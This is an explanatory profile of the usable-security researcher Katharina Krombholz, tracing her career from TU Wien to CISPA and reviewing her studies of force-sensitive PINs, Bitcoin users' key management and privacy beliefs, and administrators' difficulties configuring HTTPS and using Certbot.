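# Katharina Krombholz: career and research in usable security, from Vienna to CISPA

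## Career, conference service and present role

Katharina Krombholz is a computer scientist who studies how people use security technology and why they make mistakes with it. She trained and first worked in Vienna. She has been at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Saarland, Germany, since 2018. According to CISPA, she is tenured faculty and heads the Usable Security group.

Usable security is research on how people understand and use security technology, and on designing it so that they can use it correctly. E-mail encryption is the usual example. It scrambles a message so that only the intended reader can unscramble it, and the mathematics behind it is sound. But sender and reader must first create keys, exchange them and keep them safe, and few people without technical training ever do. In her doctoral thesis, *Usable Security and Privacy Challenges with Disruptive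 Technologies*, Krombholz-Reindl (2016) called this probably the most striking case of a wider pattern in which people who find a secure tool too difficult return to a less secure one or find a way around it. Schrittwieser and Weippl, in *Usable Security*, a set of lecture notes from Vienna, go further, saying that a system people cannot use will inevitably suffer security failures in practice.

Much of the field's work concerns mental models. A mental model is a person's understanding of how a system works, and it guides what the person does even if it is wrong. For example, an employee who believes that a VPN, the encrypted tunnel between their home and the company network, protects against every kind of attack may open an attachment they would otherwise leave alone. CISPA's list of Krombholz's publications includes a 2022 study, with Veroniek Binkhorst as first author, of experts' and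 non-experts' mental models of VPNs in a corporate setting.

### Vienna, 2005 to 2018

Krombholz studied media informatics at TU Wien (Vienna University of Technology). According to her CV on the European Forum Alpbach website, she studied for her bachelor's degree from 2005 to 2010 and her master's from 2010 to 2012. In her doctoral thesis, she thanks Dieter Merkl, her master's thesis supervisor, for encouraging her to continue, and writes that she would probably not have considered a doctorate without his support.

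In 2013 she began her doctorate at TU Wien and became a researcher at SBA Research, where she stayed until 2018. SBA Research is a nonprofit center in Vienna with more than 130 employees. It describes itself as the largest center in Austria that works only on information security. TU Wien, Graz University of Technology and the University of Vienna founded it in 2006. SBA Research's *SBA-K1 NGC* (2025), a funding factsheet, describes it only as a spin-off of TU Wien. COMET, an Austrian programme for research centers that work with companies, provides part of its funding. Two federal ministries and the state of Vienna contribute to the programme.

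From 2014 to 2018 she also taught digital forensics at FH Campus Wien, and introductory security and digital forensics at TU Wien. She taught cloud security at FH Technikum Wien from 2014 to 2016. In 2015 she was a visiting researcher at Ruhr University Bochum in Germany and at the National Institute of Informatics in Tokyo. According to the Alpbach CV, the Austrian Federal Ministry for Transport, Innovation and Technology named her FemTech Expert of the Month for July 2015, and she won the Best Poster Presentation Award at NDSS 2018, a conference on network and system security.

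Krombholz's doctoral thesis is dated 25 August 2016. Its title page lists Edgar Weippl, who co-wrote the lecture notes above, as advisor, and Peter Purgathofer and Stefanie Rinderle-Ma as reviewers. Krombholz completed the degree with distinction in November 2016. A short SBA Research news item, *Katharina Krombholz defended her PhD*, mentions three of the thesis's topics: smartphone authentication, Bitcoin, and the deployment of TLS, the protocol that encrypts a connection and authenticates the server.

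That selection gives a fair idea of her later work, but the thesis covered more topics. Krombholz-Reindl also classified the tricks of social engineers (attackers who deceive people instead of attacking machines) and trained a program to recognise online marketplaces for stolen data. Another chapter covered phishing through QR codes. For a study of wearable cameras, she interviewed people about how wearers and bystanders might agree on whether a picture was welcome. The participants preferred a separate physical device with a simple button.

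The abstract opens with the security writer Bruce Schneier's line that "people are the weakest link in the chain". The findings don't entirely fit that claim. Even experienced users in the Bitcoin survey lost keys, which does look like human weakness, but the thesis attributed weak configurations in the TLS experiment to the poor usability of what administrators had to work with.

### A PIN with pressure

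In her thesis, Krombholz went furthest toward designing something new in her work on smartphone authentication. She did this work with Thomas Hupperich and Thorsten Holz, two researchers in Bochum, and the three published the results in June 2016 at the Symposium on Usable Privacy and Security (SOUPS).

*Use the Force* (Krombholz, Hupperich and Holz, 2016) proposed a four-digit "force-PIN" to counter shoulder surfing, in which a thief watches someone type a PIN and later steals the phone. The user enters each digit with either a light or a firm press. Some phones of the time, such as the iPhone 6s, could measure how hard a finger pressed on the screen. The phone vibrates briefly to confirm a firm press, while an onlooker sees only a finger on a digit. The team set the boundary between light and firm at half the maximum pressure the hardware could measure, after trying several thresholds in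 a pre-test with nine people. It was often hard to tell which threshold was higher.

Pressure doubles the choices at each position from 10 to 20, so the number of possible four-digit codes rises from 10⁴ = 10,000 to 20⁴ = 160,000. A six-digit PIN still allows more, 10⁶ = 1,000,000. The argument for force-PINs was instead that they would be harder to observe and would spare people from remembering two more digits.

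Fifty students and employees of the university tried all three kinds of PIN in a laboratory, in random order. They chose their own codes, which for the force-PIN had to include at least one firm press, and logged in three times with each kind. The researchers did not tell them which kind the study was about.

| | Four digits | Six digits | Force-PIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible codes | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 160,000 |
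| Mean time to log in | 2.34 s | 3.33 s | 3.66 s |
| Failed attempts | 21 | 22 | 36 |
| Lockouts after three failures | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Force-PINs were clearly slower than four-digit PINs. Krombholz and colleagues emphasize that the gap to six-digit PINs was not statistically significant, since Apple had just made six digits the default. But finding no significant difference in a test on 50 people does not establish that the two are equally fast. Errors were also more frequent with force-PINs. The paper reports the four lockouts as 0.9 percent of all 450 sessions, but all four happened in the roughly 150 sessions with force-PINs, or nearly 3 percent of those sessions. However, most of the participants had never used a pressure-sensitive screen before.

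To test security, an experimenter stood close by during the sessions and tried to read the codes without the participants' knowledge. The experimenter got the digits right in 21 of 50 cases but never the complete force-PIN. Two student volunteers then watched films of a faculty member typing the same codes, with up to five replays. They got the digits right in 39 of 50 cases but also never the complete code. In those 60 cases, the digits alone would have been enough to reveal an ordinary four-digit PIN.

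The paper lists several limits of this test. The observers had no practice with force-PINs and little motivation, since they were unpaid, and both the experimenter who watched and the person on film knew the hypothesis. The patterns people chose were another weakness. Participants set 56 force-PINs, including a few replacements, and 29 of these had only one firmly pressed digit. In 23 of the 56, that digit was the first, second or last. A thief who had seen the digits and tried those three patterns would have opened about four in ten phones before the lockout.

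The paper measures this by entropy, the unpredictability of a code in bits. Each additional bit doubles the number of equally likely possibilities. Pressure would add 4 bits if people chose evenly among all 16 patterns of light and firm presses, but the participants' actual choices added 3.41 bits to the 11.42 that an earlier study had measured for iPhone users' four-digit PINs. Krombholz and colleagues report a gain of about 23 percent, but that is the pressure pattern's share of the combined figure. The gain over the digits alone is about 30 percent. Entropy is also an average over all patterns, whereas a thief with three tries would guess only the most popular ones.

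In a second study, ten iPhone owners installed the app on their own phones, and the team asked each for at least 300 successful logins over two weeks. They completed 3,748 in total, averaging 2.69 seconds each. This was almost a second faster than in the laboratory but still slower than the 1.9 seconds that other researchers had found for ordinary PINs. Five participants did all their logins on a single day and nobody took longer than four days, so the study could not seriously test whether people would remember a force-PIN over time. Six of the ten answered "maybe" when asked whether they would use the scheme on their own phones. A year later, the same three researchers, Krombholz, Hupperich and Holz (2017), discussed the future of force-sensitive authentication in *May the Force Be with You*, an article for the magazine *IEEE Internet Computing*.

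### The move to CISPA

In 2018 Krombholz left Vienna for CISPA, where she became tenure-track faculty and head of a research group. CISPA gives 2018 as its founding year, but according to European Job Days' *CISPA*, it began in October 2011 as a competence center for IT security at Saarland University, under the name Center for IT-Security, Privacy and Accountability. It now belongs to the Helmholtz Association, the largest research organisation in Germany. Its researchers work on information security and artificial intelligence, and according to Helmholtz they also cooperate closely with medicine, law and sociology.

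A tenure-track post becomes permanent if the researcher passes an evaluation. CISPA's job advertisement *Tenure-Track Faculty in all areas related to Information Security and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the current terms: five years, three fully funded research positions, one course to teach each semester, and an evaluation in the fifth year. Those who fail the evaluation get one more year. The center judges candidates on their research, how well they build and lead a group, the outside funding they win, and their contributions to the scientific community.

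Krombholz completed CISPA's tenure track in under four years. Theobald (2021) announced the result on 2 December 2021 in *First five CISPA faculty have successfully completed tenure track*. The other four were Ben Stock, Nils Ole Tippenhauer, Nico Döttling and Sven Bugiel, and the five were the first generation to complete the programme. CISPA describes its tenured posts as comparable to an endowed full professorship at a top research university. Older profiles, including the Alpbach CV, still list Krombholz as being on the tenure track.

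### Conference service

Computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences, and each conference has a program committee of researchers who review the submitted papers and decide which to accept. Committee work is mostly unpaid and takes a good deal of a senior researcher's year.

Krombholz has done most of her conference service for SOUPS. A profile at SBA Research lists her service there in 2017 and 2018, along with the general security conferences CCS and ACSAC in 2018, the web conference WWW in 2015 and several workshops. She was on the SOUPS committee again in 2021. The 2023 committee list marks four people simply as "chair", including Krombholz and Mainack Mondal of the Indian Institute of Technology Kharagpur. She and Mondal were Technical Papers Co-Chairs in 2024. According to USENIX's *Message from the SOUPS 2024 Program Co-Chairs* (2024), organisers often serve for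 two years so that each can pass on what they have learned.

The SOUPS papers co-chairs choose the reviewers for that year. As at most conferences of this kind, they also make sure each submission goes to people competent to judge it, and they are responsible for the final list of accepted papers. In 2024, the twentieth year of SOUPS, the committee accepted 33 of 156 submissions, or 21.2 percent. The co-chairs have more influence than any single reviewer over what the field publishes in a given year, mainly through their choice of reviewers.

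In 2022, Krombholz co-chaired USEC, a smaller meeting on usable security, with Prashanth Rajivan of the University of Washington. That year she also sat on the program committee of the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, which covers all of computer security. One of the committee's two chairs was Thorsten Holz, her co-author on the force-PIN study, who had also moved to CISPA by then. Her group also publishes at the USENIX Security Symposium, but she is not on the program committee listed in the 2025 proceedings.

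### The present post

As of late 2026, Krombholz still leads the Usable Security group, whose address is in St. Ingbert, near Saarbrücken. CISPA quotes her as wanting to make complex security and privacy mechanisms "more human-friendly". According to CISPA, the group studies both experts, such as administrators and developers, and users with no technical background.

Some of the thesis topics have returned in new forms. The 2026 publications on CISPA's list, *Veröffentlichungen von Katharina Krombholz*, include a paper on how organisations configure cloud services, which is related to the earlier question about TLS, and one on smart glasses and the consent of the people they film. The smart glasses paper comes ten years after the interviews about wearable cameras and a button. CISPA also still lists Bitcoin and HTTPS (web traffic sent over TLS) among the technologies the group has focused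 on.

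## What Bitcoin users understood about security and privacy

Bitcoin is a digital currency that works without a bank, so its users have to do much of what a bank does for its customers. A public ledger, the blockchain, records every payment between accounts called addresses. To spend the bitcoins at an address, a user signs the payment with that address's private key, a secret number. A thief who copies the key can spend the bitcoins, and if every copy of the key is lost, nobody can spend them. Users keep their keys in a wallet, which can be a file, an app or a sheet of paper. They need to keep the wallet safe and store a backup somewhere else. They may also want to protect their privacy. An address carries no name, but anyone who learns who owns it, such as a shop that posts a parcel to the owner, can look up its past payments in the ledger.

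An old backup of a Bitcoin wallet could lack keys the user needed. *A First Look at the Usability of Bitcoin Key Management* (Eskandari, Barrera and colleagues, 2015) describes how Bitcoin Core, the standard program, handled keys at the time. If someone had received one bitcoin and spent a tenth of it at a shop, the program sent the whole coin, and the remaining 0.9 came back as change to a new address with a new key. The program created these keys in batches of 100, so after enough payments an old backup no longer held the keys to the user's money. Users could avoid managing keys by choosing a hosted wallet, where a company keeps the keys and the customer logs in with a password. But then they had to trust the company, and thieves had a good reason to attack it. Nobody can reverse a Bitcoin payment, so a theft victim can't ask a bank to undo it.

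### The survey of 990 users

Krombholz, Aljosha Judmayer, Matthias Gusenbauer and Edgar Weippl asked how people were coping with this in *The Other Side of the Coin* (2016), which they present as the first large survey of its kind. According to SBA Research's *Paper accepted at Financial Crypto 2016*, the paper was for the Financial Cryptography conference in Barbados in February 2016. The University of Vienna's catalogue lists the 2017 conference in Malta instead, probably because the proceedings came out in 2017. Krombholz's doctoral thesis has a longer version with most of the detail.

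The survey ran online from 8 to 15 July 2015. The team advertised it on the bitcointalk forum, two Bitcoin mailing lists and Twitter, and paid 0.0042 bitcoins, then about $1.22, for each completed questionnaire. Participants earned another 29 cents for each person they recruited. To show that the offer was not a scam, the researchers published an address holding more than six bitcoins and signed it with their private key. They kept 990 of the 1,265 submissions, after removing those that were incomplete, invalid or apparently from someone who had already answered.

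The questions covered what people used Bitcoin for, which wallets they had, how they made backups, what they did to stay anonymous, what they had lost and how likely they thought 11 risks were. About 85 percent of the respondents were men, and about half had a background in IT. Some may well have written software for a living, but the questions were about their own coins, not about how developers build wallets.

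About 46 percent kept at least some of their bitcoins in a hosted wallet, and about half of these used nothing else. Krombholz-Reindl gives the answers on backups for the five most popular wallets:

| Wallet | Share of respondents | Had a backup | Had no backup | Did not know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coinbase (hosted) | 31.7% | 35.5% | 30.6% | 33.9% |
| Bitcoin Core | 23.8% | 76.3% | 14.0% | 9.7% |
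| Xapo (hosted) | 18.1% | 43.0% | 28.5% | 28.5% |
| Electrum | 12.6% | 77.6% | 16.0% | 6.4% |
| MyCelium | 9.8% | 83.5% | 12.4% | 4.1% |

The thesis treats the "did not know" answers as a lack of background knowledge, which seems a little harsh. A Coinbase customer has no key file to copy and cannot see what the company does with its own, so "I don't know" may be the most accurate answer available. The figures show that these users had left the job of looking after the keys to someone else. It is harder to tell whether they understood what they were giving up, but the answers on risk suggest that many did. Respondents ranked weaknesses in hosted wallets as the second most likely risk, behind price swings and ahead of theft by malware. They ranked flaws in the cryptography last.

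Krombholz-Reindl reports in her thesis that users with more than about $100 in bitcoins did not back up their wallets more often than users with less, and that the effect was statistically significant (p = 0.02). A significant effect means that the two groups differed, so those with more bitcoins presumably made fewer backups, but the thesis doesn't give the two rates. She concludes that backups depend on how usable the wallet is and not on how much it holds, citing the high backup rate among MyCelium users. However, careful people could also have chosen MyCelium because it makes backups easy.

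The figures on where respondents kept their bitcoins have a similar problem. Respondents reported about 8,000 bitcoins in total, although about half would not say how much they had. Nearly half of the total, 3,818 bitcoins, was in Armory, a program that the thesis rates among the most secure if people use it correctly. Five people held 3,565 of those bitcoins, and one of them held 2,000, so the total is weak evidence that people with large holdings generally chose more secure software.

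### Lost coins

According to the paper's abstract, 22 percent of the participants had lost money through security breaches or their own errors. The figure in the thesis is 22.5 percent, or about 223 people, but it counts anyone who had ever lost bitcoins or keys, which could include people who lost a key, then found the backup and lost no money.

Of those 223 or so, 43.2 percent said the loss was their own fault, for example because they formatted a hard drive or lost a device. Hardware failure was blamed by 26.5 percent, and software failure, such as a corrupted key file, by 24.4 percent. Only 18 percent mentioned hackers, malware or another breach. The percentages add up to more than 100, so some people must have named more than one cause. Many of these losses are the kind that a good backup prevents.

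More than three quarters of this group did not say whether they had recovered their keys. Among those who did, 65 percent, or roughly 32 people out of 50, had not recovered them. This is not much support for the thesis's statement that most victims lost their money permanently.

The thesis also reports that about 40 percent of participants had lost money in what they considered a major security breach. This seems inconsistent with the 22.5 percent who had ever lost bitcoins or keys. Perhaps people thought the earlier question was about keys and devices and left out money that had vanished at a company. In the whole sample, 13.1 percent had lost bitcoins in pyramid schemes and "high-yield" investment programmes, and 7.9 percent at Mt. Gox, a Tokyo exchange that collapsed in 2014. Krombholz-Reindl does not reconcile the two figures, so 22.5 percent is best read as a minimum for this group.

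The respondents said they had lost about 661 bitcoins in total. Across the whole Bitcoin system, nearly 4 million bitcoins are permanently inaccessible because of lost or forgotten keys, according to an estimate cited in *Bits Under the Mattress* (2021), a later study of crypto-asset users by Abramova and colleagues.

### Beliefs about anonymity

Almost a third of the respondents, 32.3 percent, thought Bitcoin was anonymous in itself. Another 47 percent gave the answer the researchers considered correct, that Bitcoin is not anonymous in itself but can be used anonymously. Yet about 80 percent of all respondents thought others could follow their transactions. Since 32.3 and 80 add up to more than 100, at least 12 percent of the sample must have believed both.

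Ticking both boxes may not be a contradiction, since some users may take "anonymous" to mean that nobody asks for a name. It would be a mistake to assume that a visible trail of payments can never lead to a person, but the questions did not separate that belief from a loose use of the word. In a smaller survey, reported in *Anonymity in Bitcoin*, 70 percent of 125 active users similarly credited the network with a medium or high level of anonymity.

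A quarter of the 990 respondents had used Bitcoin over Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The thesis cites work by Biryukov and others showing that this combination can let an attacker get between the user and the Bitcoin network, and recognise the user again later. So some of the people who took the most trouble over their privacy had opened themselves to a new attack. It would be unfair to say they held a false belief, because the attack was a research result and the thesis says only that Tor is a disadvantage "in certain cases".

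### Ten interviews in a bar

To explain some of these results, two of the researchers spent two hours in a local bar that accepted bitcoins and interviewed ten people who had already filled in the questionnaire. All ten were men with an IT background who used Bitcoin often. They cared so much about privacy that the researchers took notes instead of recording them.

Eight of the ten had lost keys or bitcoins, three of them at Mt. Gox. One had mislaid a physical coin with a key inside and stopped looking for it because it was worth only about $9 at the time. Another was living in Crimea when Russia annexed it, and turned to Bitcoin as a safe and cheap way to receive a salary from an American company.

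Eight of the ten interviewees said they would recommend web wallets, or wallets that derive all their keys from a single secret, to people without technical knowledge, although most were very concerned about security themselves. One wanted beginners to leave their private key on a central server so that they could recover it. These men knew the risk but thought beginners were better off with something easy to use. Six named MyCelium as the most usable wallet. It printed a sheet with part of the key on it, and the user filled in the rest by hand. Not everyone liked using paper, and one said it felt wrong to "go out of the digital realm".

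Krombholz-Reindl writes that the tenth interview added little new information. This is not surprising, since all ten participants were technical men from one local mailing list. Interviews with a more mixed group might have kept yielding new information for longer.

### Who answered, and who did not

The 990 participants were not a random sample of Bitcoin users, so the usual margin of error does not apply to the figure of 22.5 percent. They were people who read Bitcoin forums, or knew someone who did, and were willing to take part for $1.22. Five participants' links brought in 249 of them, about a quarter of the sample, and a single link brought in 91. People who arrive through the same link may well share habits and a favourite wallet. Payment in bitcoins was meant to keep out non-users, but as the thesis acknowledges, a newcomer could create an address to collect the reward.

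The sample probably skews the results in both directions. Forum readers are likely to know more than most users, which would make misconceptions look rarer than they were. People who had lost bitcoins may have been more willing to answer, while those who had lost everything and given up on Bitcoin were no longer on the forums. The thesis cites a report by the news site CoinDesk as evidence that the sample matches other data on the Bitcoin population. But groups with similar demographics may not make backups equally often.

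The survey gives stronger support to the more modest claim that many people with technical backgrounds were losing keys and misjudging their privacy, and that outside attackers accounted for only a small part of the lost keys. This claim doesn't depend on the exact percentages.

### Why users got it wrong

*User Mental Models of Cryptocurrency Systems* (Mai, Pfeffer and colleagues, 2020), presented at SOUPS, used 29 interviews to explore where people's misunderstandings come from, which questionnaires are poor at finding out. Alexandra Mai of SBA Research was the first author, and Krombholz, Gusenbauer and Weippl all took part again. This time the participants included people who did not use cryptocurrency. The researchers asked participants to draw what happens when someone buys bitcoins, and built their explanation from the interviews instead of testing a theory chosen beforehand.

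The two main problems from 2016 came up again. People failed to manage their private keys securely, and they wrongly assumed they were anonymous. Mai and colleagues trace both problems to misconceptions about how the system works, and argue that existing wallets and exchanges cannot counteract the resulting threats. In 2016, 43 percent of those who had lost coins or keys blamed themselves, but a loss is partly the fault of the software's design if the program never made clear that deleting a file meant losing the money. The study by Mai and colleagues is too small to show how common any one misconception is, so the 2016 survey's percentages remain the best figures here.

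### When a company holds the key

Both studies looked at individuals with their own money. In *Perceptions of Distributed Ledger Technology Key Management*, Guthoff, Anell and colleagues (2023) asked what happens when the owner is a financial institution. The question was becoming practical because German law had begun to let investment funds issue shares on a blockchain. Krombholz was the last of the five authors. Theobald (2023), in *Key management is a challenge for crypto funds*, credits the interviews to Carolyn Guthoff, a doctoral student at CISPA. The 13 participants, all German speakers, worked with investment funds or cryptocurrencies. The researchers studied them as potential users of such systems, not as developers.

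Four early interviews were about ways to store keys for a hypothetical fund. The other nine covered the whole life of a key, with Bitcoin as the example, and included a version of Mai's drawing task. Participants wanted several employees to have access to the same assets, managers to have more authority, and at least two people to approve a large payment.

Bitcoin's multisignature feature seems made for this. In a two-of-three arrangement, three employees each have a key and any two of them can sign. If one loses a key, the other two can still move the money. When an employee leaves, however, an administrator can't revoke the key the way they would delete an account in an ordinary system, because the employee may have copied it. Whenever someone leaves or changes jobs within the company, the company has to create new keys, distribute them and move all the assets to a new address. The move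 costs a transaction fee, which none of the participants mentioned.

Most participants therefore wanted employees never to handle keys. They preferred a custodian, either another department or an outside firm, to keep the keys on a connected system that staff would log in to like any banking program. One called letting employees look after keys themselves "the wild west". In the 2016 survey, handing over one's keys had seemed a convenience for people who did not want to deal with backups. For a regulated company it was close to a requirement, because the company needs to show who did what and who is liable. One participant still feared losing a key more than theft.

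Guthoff and colleagues conclude that managing access on the blockchain itself is unworkable for all but the smallest institutions. None of the 13 participants traded cryptocurrency for an employer, so this conclusion rests on their expectations of the work and on the researchers' own analysis of Bitcoin. The researchers recruited participants through business contacts, and a consulting firm that employed one of the researchers paid for part of the study. Still, the difficulty with departing employees follows from how Bitcoin works. A company can avoid it by controlling access in its own software, but then the money's safety depends on the security of staff logins.

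## Why administrators struggled to set up HTTPS

Most logins on the web travel over TLS. If an administrator has set it up badly, an attacker on the same network may be able to read the passwords.

TLS encrypts traffic and authenticates the server, so the browser can check that it has reached the real site. Without that check, encryption offers little protection, because the user could be connected to an impostor who reads everything and passes it on to the real site. This is called a man-in-the-middle attack.

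The check relies on certificates. A server has a public key, which anyone may see, and a private key, which should stay on the server. A certificate authority (CA), an organisation that browsers trust, signs a certificate, which is a file that links the public key to a domain name. When a browser connects, the server sends this certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. The browser and server then agree on a new secret to encrypt the session.

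To set up HTTPS by hand, an administrator creates the two keys and a certificate signing request, a block of text containing the public key and the site's name. The CA checks that the applicant controls the domain and returns a certificate. The administrator copies the certificate to the server, usually with intermediate certificates that link it to a CA the browser trusts, and configures the server to accept encrypted connections.

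HTTPS now works, but it may not be very secure. Older versions of the protocol have known weaknesses, so the administrator should switch them off. The administrator also chooses which cipher suites the server will accept. A cipher suite is a combination of algorithms for authentication and encryption, and some combinations are no longer safe. The server should also redirect visitors from plain HTTP to HTTPS. It can send an HSTS (HTTP Strict Transport Security) header, after which the browser will use only HTTPS for that site.

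### Two hours with a web server

Internet scans had shown that many servers were badly configured, but scans can't show why. For *I Have No Idea What I'm Doing*, Krombholz, Mayer and colleagues (2017) ran an experiment from 14 to 18 December 2015 in which they watched people set up HTTPS.

Each participant played the administrator of a small or medium-sized company that was about to have a security audit. They had two hours to set up HTTPS on Apache, then the most common web server program, and make it as secure as possible. The instructions did not say which settings would count as secure. The team built a simple certificate authority, which the browser already trusted, so that the peculiarities of a real one would not affect the results.

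The team wanted professional administrators but could not recruit enough, even by offering money, so it recruited students instead. It read 15 job advertisements to see what employers asked for, wrote a quiz based on those requirements, and gave it to students who had completed several security courses. It invited the 30 with the best scores, and 28 came. They averaged 9.15 out of 10 on the quiz and had a median of 25 months' experience in industry, and 17 had configured TLS before.

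Participants said what they were thinking as they worked, while an experimenter sat beside them and took notes. Psychologists call this the think-aloud method. The team also kept each participant's commands, browser history and final configuration files. It had tried filming people in a pre-test, but the cameras visibly changed how they behaved.

### What the grades measured

The team graded the results with the criteria of the SSL Test, a free service from the security company Qualys. Protocol versions and key exchange each count for 30 percent of the score and cipher strength for 40 percent, but some faults cap the grade however good the rest is. Four participants got an A, two an A-minus, 16 a B and two a C. The other four had no valid configuration when time ran out. (The paper's text gives 15 Bs, but its table lists 16.)

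The 16 servers with a B all sent the site's own certificate without the intermediate ones, which caps the grade at B. They scored about the same as the servers with an A on protocols, key exchange and ciphers. An incomplete certificate chain can make a browser show a warning, but it does not make the traffic easier to decrypt.

The grading was also lenient about the site names on certificates. Four of the 24 configurations that counted as valid had a certificate with the wrong name or none, so visitors would have seen a warning. One of the four used a self-signed certificate and still earned an A-minus.

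Krombholz and colleagues suggest that configurations on the real web are even less secure than those in the laboratory. A survey of about 142,000 popular sites at the time did find more low grades than the study, but it also found more As. Of the sites surveyed, 27.1 percent got a C, 18.5 percent failed and 34.1 percent got an A, compared with 25 percent of the study's valid configurations that got an A.

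### Where people got stuck

Participants spent much of the time searching, visiting an average of 60 websites each. One person got an A after visiting 147, and another got a B after 20. Tutorials contradicted each other or assumed a different server version, so people would follow one for a few steps and then have to switch. The paper's title comes from a participant who also did not know whether the online source was trustworthy.

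Early on, nineteen people had to create the signing request more than once, most often because they had entered the site's name incorrectly. The form labels this field "common name", which is not an obvious term for a web address. Six people made a self-signed certificate, which no CA has vouched for, and tried to upload it to the CA instead of a request. One of them had recently deployed TLS on Apache. The paper gives the first figure as 19 out of 30, and its difficulty ratings also add up to 30, so a few of the counts may include two people outside the final sample.

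Participants then had to configure Apache, whose settings are spread over several files. All but six found this structure confusing, and nine struggled to load the modules they needed. To choose cipher suites, participants copied a list from a website without questioning it. This works if the list is good and recent, but they had no way to judge whether it was. About 15 worried that strict settings would shut out old browsers, though most of them chose the more secure option anyway.

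At the end, 18 of the 28 participants believed they had finished completely. Only six had a grade in the A range, so many of the 18 must have been wrong, or at least had a different idea of what finished meant.

### What seven auditors had seen

In April 2016 the team interviewed seven security auditors from consulting firms in the German-speaking region to check whether the laboratory conditions resembled those in real companies. All seven often found weak default settings left unchanged, and five often found self-signed certificates where they served no purpose. Administrators knew the job was delicate but lacked time to learn the fundamentals. One auditor had met people in charge who were "afraid of using crypto".

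The auditors said that companies' main concern was compatibility with old browsers, but they thought this was often an excuse. A public site has to serve almost any browser, but a company knows exactly which browsers its staff use on an internal site. One auditor pointed out that HSTS does not affect compatibility at all, yet administrators rarely switched it on.

### The process or the administrator?

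Krombholz and colleagues conclude that poor usability is "by far the main reason for weak configurations". The participants knew the subject, had been told clearly to make the configuration as secure as possible, and had no other tasks, yet most fell short, often at the same points. The auditors saw similar results in companies. The researchers therefore recommend making the strongest settings part of the basic setup, so that administrators have them as soon as HTTPS works and can relax them if necessary.

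Skill clearly mattered too, since all four people without a valid configuration were among the 11 who had never set up TLS. Of the 17 who had, five got a grade in the A range, 11 got a B and one got a C. Experience seems to have helped people get a server working, but not helped them much in making it secure. This fits the paper's argument fairly well, since a better default could remove the extra steps needed to make a server secure.

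The sample is a bigger problem. The paper describes 17 participants as experienced administrators, but a later table lists only eight who had worked as administrators. Participants also had only two hours, while professionals would have had longer and perhaps a colleague to ask. On the other hand, the team told participants to put security first, which few employers do. It also studied only the first installation, not the years of renewals and newly discovered attacks that follow.

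Using only Apache also limits the findings, because the scattered files and the modules are features of that program. One auditor contrasted it with Caddy, a web server that switches on TLS by default and obtains and renews certificates automatically. If a different program can remove these obstacles, design must be part of the problem. But the study did not compare two ways of setting up HTTPS, so it could not show how much of the problem was due to design, and "by far the main reason" overstates the evidence.

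### How administrators pictured HTTPS

Administrators can follow a tutorial without knowing what a certificate is for. For *If HTTPS Were Secure, I Wouldn’t Need 2FA*, presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2019, Krombholz, Busse and colleagues interviewed 18 end users and 12 administrators about what they thought happened when they visited a site over HTTPS. Eleven of the administrators had configured HTTPS before. Participants drew three situations and explained them aloud: sending an encrypted message, shopping online and banking online.

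The researchers used the drawings to build a correct model of HTTPS and an "anti-model" of the misconceptions. The drawings by all 12 administrators and seven end users largely matched the correct model. Ten end users and two administrators drew elements of the anti-model. In the anti-model, a central service on the internet does the encrypting, and the second code that a bank asks for adds another layer of encryption. That code actually helps to prove who the customer is and has nothing to do with encryption. One end user concluded that HTTPS must be a bad protocol, since otherwise banks would not need two-factor authentication (2FA).

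The administrators' drawings were correct but lacked detail. Many could list the steps of a connection, such as the certificate check and the handshake, but most couldn't explain how these worked together. Nobody in either group drew keys in the HTTPS scenes. When asked what they expected of HTTPS, six administrators mentioned end-to-end encryption and five mentioned server authentication, but they described the two as if they were unrelated. Someone who thinks this way may see nothing wrong with a self-signed certificate, because the traffic is still encrypted.

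Six administrators also distrusted HTTPS or the browser's lock symbol, which one of them called "pure marketing". Krombholz and colleagues suggest that this distrust might make administrators less interested in configuring certificates properly. But nobody configured a server in this study, so the connection between what participants drew and how they set up servers is still a hypothesis. Almost all of these administrators had deployed HTTPS with an incomplete understanding of it.

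In slides for a 2021 talk, Krombholz writes that everything users interact with affects their mental models and decisions. On that view, an administrator's confusion comes partly from the tools. The 2019 paper suggests that future tools should either show administrators how the parts fit together or hide the parts.

### What Certbot fixed and what it left

Certbot, a program that obtains a certificate from the nonprofit certificate authority (CA) Let's Encrypt and installs it on the server, hides most of the setup steps. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, launched it in spring 2016. Let's Encrypt had opened to the public in the same month as the experiment with the 28 students, which tested the older process. Its certificates are free, which removed an obstacle unrelated to usability. In an earlier survey of 755 webmasters, some had said they deliberately used certificates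 that browsers would reject because CAs charged so much. *Let's Encrypt* (2019), a paper by the CA's builders, reports that it had issued more than 538 million certificates by January 2019.

*A Usability Evaluation of Let's Encrypt and Certbot* (Tiefenau, von Zezschwitz et al., 2019) made the comparison that the 2017 study lacked. Its first author was Christian Tiefenau of the University of Bonn, and Krombholz was one of four co-authors. Thirty-one computer science students set up HTTPS on Apache twice, once with Certbot and once by hand with a traditional CA. Half started with Certbot and half with the traditional CA, in case practice or tiredness affected the second attempt. This time the researchers did not select the best students. They stated the security requirements and told participants to check their work with the Qualys test. Participants could ask for help over chat, but the researchers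 counted a step as failed if someone needed a direct solution to a certificate problem.

| | Certbot | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded, of 31 | 28 (90%) | 16 (52%) |
| Questions to the help channel | 10 | 42 |
| Median time* | 18 min | 65 min |
| Grade of A-minus or better* | 13 | 16 |
| Switched on HSTS* | 3 | 3 |

*Only the 16 participants who succeeded with both methods.

Twelve people succeeded only with Certbot, and nobody succeeded only by hand. Certbot helped less experienced participants most. Among the 18 who had configured between one and five web servers before, eight succeeded only with Certbot. Of the seven who had configured six or more, six succeeded both ways. A study by Bernhard and others had found no reliable difference between the two approaches, but it had only nine participants in one experiment and ten in another.

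Certbot was faster for people who could already set up HTTPS, but it did not improve their grades. All 16 who finished by hand got at least an A-minus, whereas most of the 2017 participants got a B. These 16 are a select group, since only half finished. But they also knew what was required, had a test to run and used a CA whose website gave them examples to follow. At least some of the earlier participants probably got Bs because they had to guess what was required.

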